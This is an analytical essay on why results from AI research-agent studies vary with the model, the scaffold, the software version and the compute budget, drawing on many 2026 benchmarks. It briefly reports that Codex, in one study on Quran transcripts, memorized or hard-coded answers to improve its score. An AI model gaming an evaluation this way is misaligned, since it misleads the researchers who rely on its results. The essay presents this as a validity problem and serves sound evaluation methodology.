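*What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (Wijaya, 2026) provides some evidence that changes discovered by an agent can work on other types of data. Agents using GPT-5.4 in Codex ran Karpathy's loop on English text, protein sequences, and molecules written as strings of characters. When Wijaya applied 41 of the agents' changes to the other types of data, every one worked with less than 1% degradation. The best designs differed by type of data, but they seem to have differed because the searches took different paths, not because each type needs its own design.

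A 1% limit is fairly loose for gains this small. If it refers to the loss, 1% is about 0.011 on English text, where the agents' entire gain was 0.030. The result therefore rules out serious harm from transferring a change, but the change could still have lost a substantial part of its benefit.

The usefulness of searching over architectures depended more on the data. On English text, changes to the model's architecture accounted for 81% of the improvement. On molecules, agents that could only tune settings such as the learning rate gained about 50% more than agents that could also change the architecture. Researchers who studied only English text would have chosen the wrong kind of search for molecules.

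Testing on new problems can also change which agent ranks first, even when every agent's method transfers. In *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026), agents improved programs for problems such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. The improved programs still beat the original human-designed programs on larger and differently structured problems. But the GPT agent's route-finding program, which had been the best on the training problems, ranked last among the agents' programs on the new ones.

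## How the model and its scaffold change the result

An agent with a different backend might try other ideas or stop sooner. The difference could come from the model, the scaffold or the way the two work together, and researchers can't separate these causes by testing only one backend.

The scaffold alone can make a large difference. On the public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5 scored 33.9% with the Mini-SWE-Agent scaffold and 49.6% with Codex, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). The comparison was not a controlled experiment, so other settings may have differed too.

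### What a scaffold controls

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, define a scaffold as whatever assembles the model's input text, carries out the model's actions and returns the results, and ends the run. They ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times per combination. The scaffold and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variance in scores. The scaffolds usually differed more in how often agents gave an answer than in how good the answers were.

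How a scaffold handles context matters when the material is longer than the model can read at once. In the same study, the model Gemma 4 correctly answered 49% of questions about long patient histories when run in a scaffold called ZeroClaw, and 77% when run in Codex. An agent on its hundredth experiment has a similar problem, because the scaffold may have shortened or dropped the record of the first ten.

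Tools and instructions can make up for a weak model. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a small model scored 75.0% on a task that involved approving budget requests. An automated search then gave the scaffold a fixed plan, removed unneeded tools and blocked the model from sending the same message twice. Accuracy rose to 98.3%, slightly above the 97.3% of a much larger model in the ordinary scaffold. The method worked best on repetitive tasks, so it would probably help less with open-ended research, where nobody can write the plan in advance.

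A scaffold can do so much of a task that the choice of model hardly affects the result. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to download records and remove duplicates. When the scaffold handled the retries, the duplicates and the submission, all seven models submitted identical files. When the models had to do this themselves, four scored 1.00, GPT-4o averaged 0.40, and two scored zero.

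How a scaffold handles errors is less visible but can determine whether a run succeeds. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, paired five models with four scaffolds on three sets of computer tasks. One scaffold, OpenHands, ends a run when the agent keeps repeating the same failed action. It ended 55 runs this way, and in 48 of them the model Kimi K3 had repeatedly sent an edit command without the text to insert. On one task, Kimi had finished its design but written no code when OpenHands stopped it. The same design passed in two other scaffolds.

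Another scaffold, PI, puts no time limit on a command unless the model sets one. GPT-6 Astra set one on most of its commands, but 34 of the PI runs got stuck on a last command that never finished. The ResearchGym agent similarly waited eight hours for a crashed training job.

Scaffolds also differ in their default settings, including how much the model reasons before it acts. Li and colleagues chose "high" reasoning effort in every scaffold, but warn that the label may not mean the same amount of reasoning in each. They also had to raise OpenHands' default limit of about 16,000 output tokens. Someone who kept that default would have tested the same models with a tighter output limit.

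Finally, a model may work best in the scaffold its developer used in training. Li and colleagues cite an experiment with Polar, a method for training a model further inside a chosen scaffold. Polar raised one model's score by 22.6 points in Codex but only 0.6 in Qwen Code, the model's own scaffold, presumably because the model had already learned to use Qwen Code well.

A company's own scaffold isn't always best for its models. *Harness-Bench* (2026) cites an earlier finding that proprietary models do best in their makers' own tools. But in *Finding the Right Fit*, GPT-6 Astra never got its highest score in Codex, although Claude Opus 5 did best in Claude Code on two of the three task sets.

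### Rediscovering published findings

Most of these tasks are far from research. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It gives an agent a question from a published study of language models, such as how a model's accuracy depends on where in a long text the relevant information appears. The agent has to design the experiments, run them and draw a conclusion. Another language model then compares the agent's claims with the published findings. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the agent's claims that are right with the share of the published findings the agent recovered.

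| Backend | Average score on 30 tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 in Claude Code | 46.7 |
| GPT-5 in Codex | 41.9 |
| GPT-5 in OpenHands | 37.9 |
| o4-mini in OpenHands | 31.9 |

Replacing o4-mini with the stronger GPT-5 in OpenHands added about six points. Moving GPT-5 from OpenHands to Codex added four, so on these averages changing the scaffold had about two thirds the effect of changing the model. Both differences are rough because scores varied a lot between runs. The scaffold comparison may also reflect a difference in reasoning effort, since Codex ran GPT-5 at medium and OpenHands may have used another setting.

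On five additional tasks about the behavior of neural networks in general, GPT-5 no longer consistently beat o4-mini in OpenHands, and it exceeded the 60-minute limit on three of the five. In Codex, GPT-5 finished the same tasks in time. A researcher who compared the two models only in OpenHands and only on these tasks might have concluded that the stronger model was no better at research.

Five tasks are too few to establish much, especially with results this unstable. One agent averaged 33.3 on one task with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what one perfect run and two zeros would give.

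Wang and colleagues also report that the main kind of failure changed, which they connect with the move from OpenHands to Codex. On the original 30 tasks, agents mostly went wrong in planning the study or drawing conclusions from it. On the additional tasks, which needed more compute, they mostly went wrong in writing and running the code. Because the tasks had changed too, the scaffold may be only part of the reason.

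A second backend can also make the same mistake as the first. One task asked whether language models show racial bias in medical predictions. The original researchers removed every hint of race from the patients' notes and then added a single label, so that only the label differed. All four backends instead added labels to notes that still contained other clues, and none scored above 34.2. If two backends reach the same wrong conclusion, a replication that checks only whether they agree will appear to succeed.

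### Different experiments, similar results

A scaffold can change how an agent does research without much effect on its final score. In *Prime Agent*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a scaffold of that name, which keeps a Python session open for the model throughout the run. Three models attempted Prime Intellect's task of training a small language model in as few steps as possible. Each model did two or three runs in Prime Agent and two or three in one other scaffold.

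In Prime Agent, the models often ran side experiments outside the training script. For example, a model might try a new optimizer on artificial data before using it in a full training run. DeepSeek V4 Pro ran about six times as many side experiments per training run in Prime Agent as in Claude Code. Karten and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's own scaffold runs code much as Prime Agent does, so the model had probably worked this way in training. They did not test this explanation.

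Kimi K3 also worked differently in the two scaffolds. In Prime Agent, it wrote a function for testing ideas and used it for about ninety quick trials and all 19 of its verified records. In its own scaffold, it edited the files directly and built no similar tool.

The final records differed little between scaffolds relative to the noise, but with so few runs the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The side experiments might also matter more on a task where each training run takes hours and a quick trial can make one unnecessary.

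Whether the scaffold matters depends on what the study measures. DeepSeek rarely experiments outside the main script when it runs in Claude Code, but that is not true of DeepSeek in general, even if its score in Claude Code was a good guide to its score in other scaffolds.

### When agents stop

Backends also differ in how long they keep trying. In the study on Quran transcripts, Askarbekuly and colleagues let agents run up to 30 experiments in an hour and told them to stop after about 15 in a row without improvement. In the first round, Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, though only two to four of them had failed to improve the score. Codex ran between 16 and 30 experiments and spent about a minute or less on each, while Claude Code spent one and a half to three minutes.

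After 13 experiments, Codex's error scores were between 0.026 and 0.044, and Claude Code's were between 0.062 and 0.088. The rest of Codex's tenfold lead came from later experiments, in which it memorized answers. At that point in the study, Claude Code's early stopping looked like good judgment.

In the second round, however, Codex's programs averaged an error of 0.085 on held-out recordings in identifying the verses and dividing up the transcript, compared with 0.121 for Claude Code's. Codex's error also varied very little from run to run. Its extra work had apparently not harmed the general part of its programs, and may have improved it.

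One of Codex's three programs, however, misclassified ordinary speech as recitation in one recording. Only two held-out recordings tested for this mistake, so it added 0.5 to that program's error. With the mistake included, Codex's average error was 0.251, about twice Claude Code's 0.121. Which backend's gains generalized better therefore depends on how much weight a reader gives that one recording.

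Askarbekuly and colleagues also tried two other tools under less controlled conditions. Cursor stopped after five to nine experiments and had the worst held-out error at 0.273, excluding the test for ordinary speech. Antigravity ran 12 to 16 experiments and came close to Claude Code at 0.125. This fits the idea that persistence helps, but the four tools also used different models. The main comparison has the same problem, since Claude Code and Codex differ in both model and scaffold. It also rests on three runs of each on one task.

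### Does the order of the models change?

If a scaffold changed every model's score by the same amount, a study could use any scaffold and still rank the models correctly. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues tested whether scaffolds do this on τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers. They ran three models in each of the benchmark's four scaffolds, on the same 15 retail tasks.

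| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 11 of 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Act | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| ReAct | 8 | 7 | 6 |

The order of the models changes with the scaffold. GPT-4o ties with Sonnet in the Act scaffold but comes last in ReAct. However, each combination of model and scaffold was tried only once on each task. When Zhang and colleagues repeated one combination, Sonnet solved 13 tasks instead of 11, a difference as large as most of those between models.

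The table is consistent with no interaction between model and scaffold. If each model and each scaffold adds or subtracts a fixed number of tasks, the best fit comes within one task of all 12 results. The test is therefore decent evidence that ReAct is a poor scaffold for these tasks, since all three models did worst with it, but very weak evidence that which model is better depends on the scaffold. The test also covers customer service, and research agents may behave differently.

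Li and colleagues provide stronger evidence. The table gives the number of tasks solved, out of 63, on a newer version of Terminal-Bench.

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 22 | 19 | 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 33 | 38 | 34 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 27 | 20 | 26 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Claude beats GPT by five tasks in OpenHands and loses by 19 in PI. Claude's lead in OpenHands is less than one standard error if the results are independent, so it could be luck. The 24-task swing between scaffolds is about three standard errors and less likely to be luck, although it is the largest of many comparisons one could pick from the table. The size of GPT's lead probably depends on the scaffold, but the evidence that Claude is the better model in OpenHands is weaker.

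For four of the five models, the best scaffold also depended on the set of tasks. The fifth, Kimi, did best in openJiuwen on all three sets, by 5.6 to 11.1 percentage points. When a model's output hit the length limit, openJiuwen kept the partial reasoning and prompted the model to continue, while PI ended the run. This difference decided the outcome in two of the six pairs of Kimi runs that Li and colleagues compared between those two scaffolds.

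These are not research tasks either. But the results, together with the low inter-scaffold reliability that Hardy and colleagues estimated for some benchmarks, are a good reason not to assume that a ranking from one scaffold holds in another.

### When model and scaffold abilities add up

Other evidence suggests that interactions between models and scaffolds are small enough to ignore for some purposes. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, give each model and each scaffold a single ability, give each task a difficulty, and predict

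probability of success = σ(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The formula is additive, meaning that it has no term for a model that suits a particular scaffold. A scaffold that is better by 1 raises the chance of success from 50% to 73% on a medium task, and from 5% to about 12% on a hard one, whichever model is inside it.

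To test the formula, Ge and colleagues hid all the results of some model-scaffold pairs. The remaining data included each of those models in other scaffolds and each of those scaffolds with other models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs, the formula gave a randomly chosen success from the hidden results a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure 93.0% of the time. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it did so 92.3% of the time. Predictions based on task difficulty alone did so 85.2% and 83.9% of the time, respectively.

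Additivity would save a replicator a lot of work. Six models and five scaffolds make 30 pairs, but if abilities add up, ten well-chosen pairs are enough to estimate all of them. In the smallest case, a researcher who has tested model A in scaffolds 1 and 2, and model B in scaffold 1, can predict the missing result:

B in 2 = A in 2 + B in 1 − A in 1

The prediction combines three noisy results, so its variance is three times that of testing B in scaffold 2 directly with the same number of runs. It is still a useful first guess. On SWE-bench Verified, the additive prediction for a new pair was about as accurate as an estimate from running the pair on ten random tasks, but it no longer helped once the pair had been run on about 40.

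The saving could be even larger when comparing a team with a lone agent. A team whose members all use the same model is a kind of scaffold. If the scaffold's ability simply added to the model's, the team's advantage on this scale would be the same with every model, and a study could measure it with only one.

The result from Ge and colleagues is too coarse to justify that. Their data mixes easy tasks with hard ones and weak models with strong ones, so a formula can predict most successes from those large differences and still get the smaller ones wrong. Their baseline also ignored which model the agent used, so much of the improvement over it may come from knowing the model, and little from knowing the scaffold.

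Other formulas did almost as well on SWE-bench Verified. Taking the larger of the model's and the scaffold's abilities, instead of their sum, scored 93.7% on hidden results, compared with 93.9% for the sum. But a better scaffold always helps under the sum, while under the maximum it does nothing for a model whose ability is already higher than the scaffold's. A replicator who needs to know whether a team helps a strong model would therefore get opposite answers from the two formulas.

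The Terminal-Bench table from Li and colleagues has the same problem. A fit that adds a model average and a scaffold average explains 90% of the variation among the table's 20 results, and nearly all of that is due to the models. Part of the remaining 10% is luck. But the fit puts GPT about eight tasks ahead of Claude in every scaffold, when GPT actually ranged from five tasks behind to 19 ahead. The fit is good because it separates GPT from DeepSeek, which nobody doubted, but it fails on the close comparison between GPT and Claude, which someone choosing a model would care about.

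Averages over many tasks hide most of these mismatches. PI's lack of a time limit matters only when a command hangs and the model has set no limit, but it can then ruin the task. A few such failures barely change an average over a hundred tasks, but one may determine the entire result of a study with a single task.

The estimates by Hardy and colleagues show the same effect. The standard deviation of the mismatch between model and scaffold falls from about 0.66 log-odds on a single benchmark to about 0.40 when averaged over nine.

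Ge and colleagues warn that additivity could break down as developers train more models together with specialized scaffolds. Their data covers only coding tasks with a pass-or-fail result, so nobody yet knows how well additivity holds for a night of open-ended experiments.

### Version drift

Someone replicating a study may not be able to use the original backend. Companies update the models they host and eventually withdraw them, and they frequently release new versions of their scaffolds. The agents in *FIRE-Bench* ran mostly in August 2025, and Codex and Claude Code used whatever model was then their default. Wang and colleagues note that these defaults may change, so the same command could run a different agent today.

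Providers can also remove settings. Zhang and colleagues wanted to run every model at temperature 0, but the service for Claude Fable 5 rejected the setting as out of date. Some tools don't let the user specify the model. In the Quran study, Cursor chose a model automatically.

Even when a study fixes the model's name, a different model may do some of the work. Li and colleagues sent every request to the model's own developer and turned off substitutes, but in one of their configurations, DeepSeek's service passed the images in four tasks to a different DeepSeek model.

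It helps to record the versions, as Askarbekuly and colleagues did for both of their main tools. Researchers can often reinstall an old command-line tool, but they can't reinstall a model that exists only on a company's servers.

Once the original model is unavailable, every replication also tests a new backend. Suppose a team of agents beat a lone agent in 2026 but not two years later. The first result may have been luck, or the team may have compensated for a weakness that the newer model doesn't have. However many times researchers run the new model, they can't tell which explanation is right. They can avoid this problem only by testing several backends while the original is still available, or by using a model that anyone can keep a copy of.

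*MedicalHarness* uses open-weight models that ran on the researchers' own machines, so other people can run exactly the same models for as long as they keep the files. But these models, which have between 26 and 120 billion parameters, are much weaker than the hosted models behind most research agents. Repeating the study exactly may therefore show little about the agents that people actually use.

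## How the compute budget changes the result

Rerunning the same model in the same scaffold still requires choosing how long the agent may work. Studies set this limit in different ways, and a system that wins under one limit can lose under another.

### What a budget limits

| Budget | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training time per experiment | Five minutes in autoresearch | How many experiments the agent runs |
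| Number of experiments | 30 in the study on Quran transcripts | How long each experiment takes |
| Model tokens | A billion per run in the tests by Zhang and colleagues | GPU time and hours on the clock |
| Money | $10 of model use per run in ResearchGym | Anything the money doesn't have to pay for |
| Wall-clock time | One night | How many GPUs or agents work at once |

Unlike the other limits on compute, training time per experiment changes the problem the agent is solving as well as how much effort it can put in. For example, the best learning rate for a five-minute training run may be a poor choice for a long one.

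Runs with the same credit budget can also differ widely in length. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) gave agents 10,000 credits, or about $100 of model use, on each of several tasks. A typical run lasted 5 hours on a task about tracing groundwater pollution and 80 hours on a programming-contest problem. Most of that time went to the agents' own solvers and training jobs, which used no credits.

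Token counts are a poor guide to cost. On the everyday office tasks in *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek V3.2 used about twice as many tokens per attempt as Claude Opus 4.6 but cost a ninth as much. Two systems given "the same compute" may therefore have had equal tokens, GPU time or spending, but usually not all three.

### Curves that cross

A result at one budget is a single point on a curve of score against budget. Suppose that a lone agent and a team of four work on the same task, and that their scores after h hours are

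lone agent: 0.30 + 0.05 × log₂(h)

team: 0.10 + 0.10 × log₂(h)

The team starts slowly, perhaps because its members first have to divide up the work, but it gains twice as much from each doubling of the time.

| Hours | Lone agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

A study that ran both systems for eight hours would find the lone agent ahead by 0.05, but at 64 hours it would find the team ahead by 0.10. Repeating the eight-hour comparison would measure the lone agent's lead more precisely, but it would not show that the team leads at 64 hours.

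Which system wins also depends on whether the budget is measured in clock time or tokens. The team wins when both systems run for 64 hours. But if every agent uses tokens at the same rate, the team uses four times as many per hour as a lone agent. With the tokens that a lone agent uses in 64 hours, the team can run for only 16 hours, and it scores 0.50 to the lone agent's 0.60. On equal tokens, the team doesn't catch up until each system has used 256 agent-hours.

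### Agents and experts with more time

In early comparisons of agents with people, which group scored higher depended on the time limit. RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR released in 2024, tested both at several limits. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts when given two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents at 32 hours. The two-hour results alone would have suggested that agents were much better researchers than the experts.

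One explanation is that agents quickly run out of improvements they can find. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, argues that an agent can usually either do a job more cheaply than a person or not do it at all, so the returns on further spending fall steeply. This would also explain why an agent that beats a person with $1,000 doesn't gain twice as much with $2,000.

METR (2026) defined the "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which people become more cost-effective than an agent. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and spent up to $10,000 on each run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The horizon was about $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8.

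These figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress. METR assumed $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, based largely on interviews with two contributors. If the true cost is $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it is $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The human figure covers only labor, while experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs. In another note, METR (2026) calls money a more natural scale than time for comparing agents with people, but researchers still have to decide which costs to include.

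### Forty GPU-hours in TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared models with human experts, who had far more than two hours. It set eight tasks in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test decided which experiments to run and interpreted their results, while a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, wrote and ran the code. The experts directed the same coding agent, so their own programming speed should matter little.

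Each run ended after 40 hours of work by one H100 GPU or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever came first. Only time when the GPU was busy counted toward the 40 hours, and models had no token limit. The GPU limit was nearly always the effective one, since no expert and only 1.3% of model runs reached 120 hours.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, with at least two per task, and used the best attempt on each task as the baseline. They tested 20 models, six times per task. Their main measure, the compute multiplier, compares how much compute two runs needed to reach the weaker run's final score. If an expert needed all 40 GPU-hours to reach that score and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. Because each run had one GPU and did one experiment at a time, this means the model took half the time on the same hardware, not that half the hardware would have been enough.

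Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This estimate is indirect. A direct comparison with the experts can't measure how far a model exceeds the best expert's score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and converted the result. The baseline probably favors the experts, because it uses their best attempt on each task but the average of the model's runs.

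The interval is wide mainly because multipliers often differed by orders of magnitude between tasks, and because Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks and completed only the other seven.

The crossing seen in RE-Bench did not reappear in TasteVal. On the four tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plot scores against spending, Opus 5.5 consistently did better than the experts at lower cost. The experts had worked for a median of 67 hours, and Jaffe and Sherburn found no clear evidence that more GPU time would have put the experts ahead. Better models probably explain part of the difference, but the tasks also differ from those in RE-Bench, and TasteVal's were chosen for their fast, reliable scoring.

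A limit on experiments or spending could still have changed the comparison. The experts proposed an average of 49 experiments per run and Opus 5.5 proposed 24, so a cap of 24 would have stopped many experts about halfway. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, people typically changed one thing per experiment, while another Claude model, Fable 5.1, put several training runs into each experiment. Equal spending would have helped the models, because an average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, including salary.

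Within the 40 hours, GPU time made little difference to the ranking. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut every run off at 10 hours, the models' ranking had a correlation of at least 0.97 with their ranking at 40 hours, and the multiplier for Opus 5.5 stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 at every cutoff from 10 hours on. This is good evidence that the models' curves rarely cross in that range. However, an agent that knows it has 40 hours may plan differently from one that has 10, so the first 10 hours of a long run are not quite the same as a 10-hour run.

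### Two doubling times from the same runs

In the TasteVal runs, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), but the final score after the full budget, measured against the best expert, has doubled only every 14.6 months (8.4 to 29.8).

A small gain in final score can reflect a large gain in efficiency because scores rise slowly late in a run. Suppose that each doubling of GPU time adds 0.10 to a model's score, and that each new model scores 0.10 higher than the last at every budget. If the first model finishes a 40-hour run at 1.00, the second finishes at 1.10, a 10% improvement. But the second model reached 1.00 at 20 hours, so it is twice as efficient. After ten such steps, the final score has doubled once, from 1.00 to 2.00, while efficiency has doubled ten times.

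In the measured results, efficiency rose faster than the final score. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold, from 0.28 to 2.30, while the final score rose about 63%, from 0.70 to 1.14 times the expert's. On the fitted trends, three months of progress doubles a model's efficiency and raises its final score by about 15%.

The trends also cover different periods. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, when there was a clear break in the trend. Final scores may also have started rising faster, but the evidence for a break was too weak (p = 0.12), so they fitted one line from 2023 onward.

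The right rate depends on the claim. A laboratory that wants a known result sooner should look at efficiency, while one that wants the best result from a fixed amount of GPU time should look at the final score. The choice strongly affects forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the three-month doubling into a model of AI progress, the model's median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes, among other things, that efficiency on small tasks grows as fast as efficiency in frontier research.

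### Thinking longer between experiments

TasteVal did not cap tokens, and token use varies between models and between settings of the same model. With the same GPU budget, Claude Opus 5.0 had a compute multiplier of 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. It was therefore behind the best experts at low effort and ahead of them at maximum.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tried a scaffold that kept Opus 5.0 working during an experiment until the model had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. On six tasks, the model was 1.38 times as efficient with this scaffold as with the ordinary one at maximum effort, but the interval, 0.86 to 2.18, is wide enough to include no difference. The new scaffold also cost 53% more. The transcripts show that the model searched more of the literature with it and often made numerical predictions before an experiment finished.

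*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested models' judgment at decision points in long tasks and found that a larger reasoning budget did not change their accuracy. The models reasoned longest where they were least accurate. The paper suggests that the evidence needed to choose correctly appeared only in later work. If so, the two findings are compatible, because a model in TasteVal can use its extra thinking to plan an experiment and then see the result, while a model in *The Tasteful Agent* has to choose before the evidence exists.

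### One long run, four short ones or a branching search

The same total compute budget can also be used in different ways. Cai and colleagues compared three of them on 13 tasks, including packing shapes into a rectangle, breaking encryption and training a very small image classifier. One was a single run with the whole budget. Another was four independent runs with a quarter of the budget each, of which only the best counted.

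The third, fork-and-flush, is a branching search. Four agents start separately, and the one with the best score continues alone. After a third of the budget, and again after two thirds, the search splits into four agents that each start with the leader's files but an empty chat history. Each branch gets about 6% of the budget, and the best one becomes the new leader, so more than half of the total goes to branches that the search abandons.

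The branching search still had the highest average score on 12 of the 13 tasks. On a scale where 0 is the worst result on a task and 1 the best, it averaged 0.78, compared with 0.54 for the best of four short runs and 0.47 for one long run.

| Task | One long run | Best of four short runs | Branching search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing shapes | 88.6 | 90.7 | 94.4 |
| Tracing groundwater pollution | 64.6 | 76.5 | 85.9 |
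| Ordering 1,000 elements by trial and error | 24.6 | 26.2 | 49.5 |
| A programming-contest problem (AHC014) | 23.7 | 20.7 | 57.5 |
| Breaking encryption (problems solved out of 200) | 155.3 | 141.1 | 144.6 |

Long runs did poorly because they tended to stay with their first ideas. On one contest problem, eight runs ended with scores from 68 to 100, and the gaps remained after much more work. Cai and colleagues had a language model compare the programs from these runs, and found that each run mostly kept refining one kind of solution. Extra budget then goes into refining that solution further, while a new run may find a better one.

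Splitting the budget into four runs gave a higher average than one long run on nine tasks, a lower average on three and the same average on one. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Breaking encryption was the clearest case where splitting did worse. Single steps there could run for up to two days, so a quarter of the budget may have been too little for each run.

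Branching and clearing the chat history both seem to contribute to the branching search's score. On the 11 tasks where Cai and colleagues tested them separately, one long run scored 0.45, clearing the history without branching scored 0.55, branching without clearing it scored 0.57, and the full method scored 0.71.

The budget probably favored branching. Cai and colleagues set most budgets at the point where single runs had stopped improving, so a long run had the least to gain from continuing. They also never told the agents how much budget remained, so agents had no reason to plan for a long run. One long run might compare better with a smaller budget, or with agents that were told their limit. Credits count only tokens, so the three methods may also have used different amounts of processor time.

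How much results vary between runs probably matters as well, because trying several starts helps little when they would all reach the same result. In a separate test on logic puzzles, results varied most when a model scored about halfway between random guessing and a strong conventional solver, and hardly at all on puzzles that were trivial or hopeless.

These results complicate comparisons between a team and a lone agent. A team may beat one long run only because its members start from different places, as four separate agents also would. Giving the team and the lone agent the same total compute doesn't rule this out. A study also has to compare the team with the best of several short runs.

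### Reasoning effort and message limits

Two tests of agents doing other kinds of work show that a larger budget can help one model far more than another. Ye and colleagues ran two models at three reasoning settings on 161 office tasks. The table gives the share of tasks each model passed in all three attempts.

| Reasoning budget | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 32.3% | 57.8% | 25.5 |
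| Medium | 34.2% | 61.5% | 27.3 |
| High | 55.9% | 60.2% | 4.3 |

Gemini gained 23.6 points from low to high reasoning effort, while GPT-5.4's score varied by at most 3.7 points across settings. GPT-5.4 led at every setting, but its lead shrank to about a sixth of its original size. Someone who tested only the low and medium settings would have concluded that reasoning effort hardly matters for either model.

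Part of the reason may be how much each model does by default. At the low setting, GPT-5.4 already made 12.5 tool calls per attempt, more than Gemini made at the high one (11.6). Gemini may have been stopping too early until the larger budget made it continue. The measure probably also exaggerates the improvement, because a task counts only if the model passes it three times in a row.

A hard limit can hurt results more than a low reasoning setting. In *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026), four agents answered clinical questions by searching the medical literature, with the published review that contained the answer hidden from them. Each agent could exchange at most 40 messages, and 43 of 160 attempts ended without an answer. An agent that has to submit a final answer may have nothing when it reaches its limit, whereas Karpathy's loop always has its best version so far.

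Gumus then raised the cap to 80 messages for three of the agents on the 24 questions where at least one agent had run out of messages.

| Agent | Score with 40 messages | Score with 80 messages | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| muse-glimmer | 0.275 | 0.569 | 0.295 (0.163 to 0.410) |
| ornith-1.5 | 0.113 | 0.400 | 0.286 (0.167 to 0.416) |
| qwen3.8 | 0.379 | 0.451 | 0.072 (−0.094 to 0.238) |

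With the larger cap, muse-glimmer overtook qwen3.8 and matched the fourth agent, nemotron-3.5-super, which had scored 0.562 on these questions with only 40 messages. Gumus concluded that the original ranking depended on the budget and declined to present it as a property of the models.

The extra messages do not account for the whole gain. The test also raised the limits on tokens, time and context, and a software update had changed one of the sampling settings. More importantly, Gumus chose the questions because an agent had run out of messages on them, and some of those failures were due to chance. The first cap had cut off 42 attempts by these three agents. When the agents tried again, they finished 15 of the 42 within 40 messages.

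## Which conclusions a single-configuration study supports

Gumus's ranking of the agents changed with the message limit, but other conclusions from the same test still hold. If an agent answered a clinical question correctly within 40 messages, that shows an agent can do so, whatever happens with a limit of 80 messages. How much one configuration can support therefore depends on whether the conclusion is that something is possible or that it holds across configurations.

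### What one success or one failure proves

One example proves that some agent can do a task and refutes the claim that no agent can. Garikaparthi and colleagues found that GPT-5 surpassed a withheld conference method in one of its 15 ResearchGym runs, and they did not need a second backend to show that this is possible. One failure refutes the claim that an agent always succeeds, but no number of successes can prove that claim.

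| Claim | After one clear success | After one clear failure |
|---|---|---|
| No agent can do this task | False | Still open |
| Some agent can do this task | True | Still open |
| This agent always does this task | Still open | False |
| This agent usually does this task | Slightly more likely | Slightly less likely |
| This agent is better than another | Unknown without the other agent's results | Unknown without the other agent's results |

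The success or failure has to be genuine. A program with hard-coded answers, like Codex's in the Quran study, doesn't prove that an agent can identify verses, and a run that ends because a server went down does little to refute a claim about an agent's abilities. These inferences require internal validity but not external validity.

An existence claim has little content, because it is equally true of an agent that succeeds once in two attempts and one that succeeds once in a million. It is still enough for some decisions. For example, anyone whose plans assume that agents can't do something has to change those plans after a single success.

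Existence claims also stay true longer than claims that no agent can do a task, because the next model may disprove such a negative claim but can't undo an earlier success.

### Mook's defense of artificial experiments

The psychologist Douglas Mook made a similar argument in his 1983 article *In Defense of External Invalidity*. He thought people too often dismissed laboratory experiments as artificial without asking what the experimenters wanted to conclude.

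One of Mook's examples was Harry Harlow's work with infant rhesus monkeys. Harlow gave the monkeys two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in terry cloth. They clung to the cloth mother even when only the wire one gave milk. According to a leading theory, infants become attached to their mothers because mothers feed them, which implied that these monkeys would prefer the wire mother. Wild monkeys never encounter either object, and Harlow's monkeys were not a random sample, but the result could still count against the theory because the theory made a prediction about this setting.

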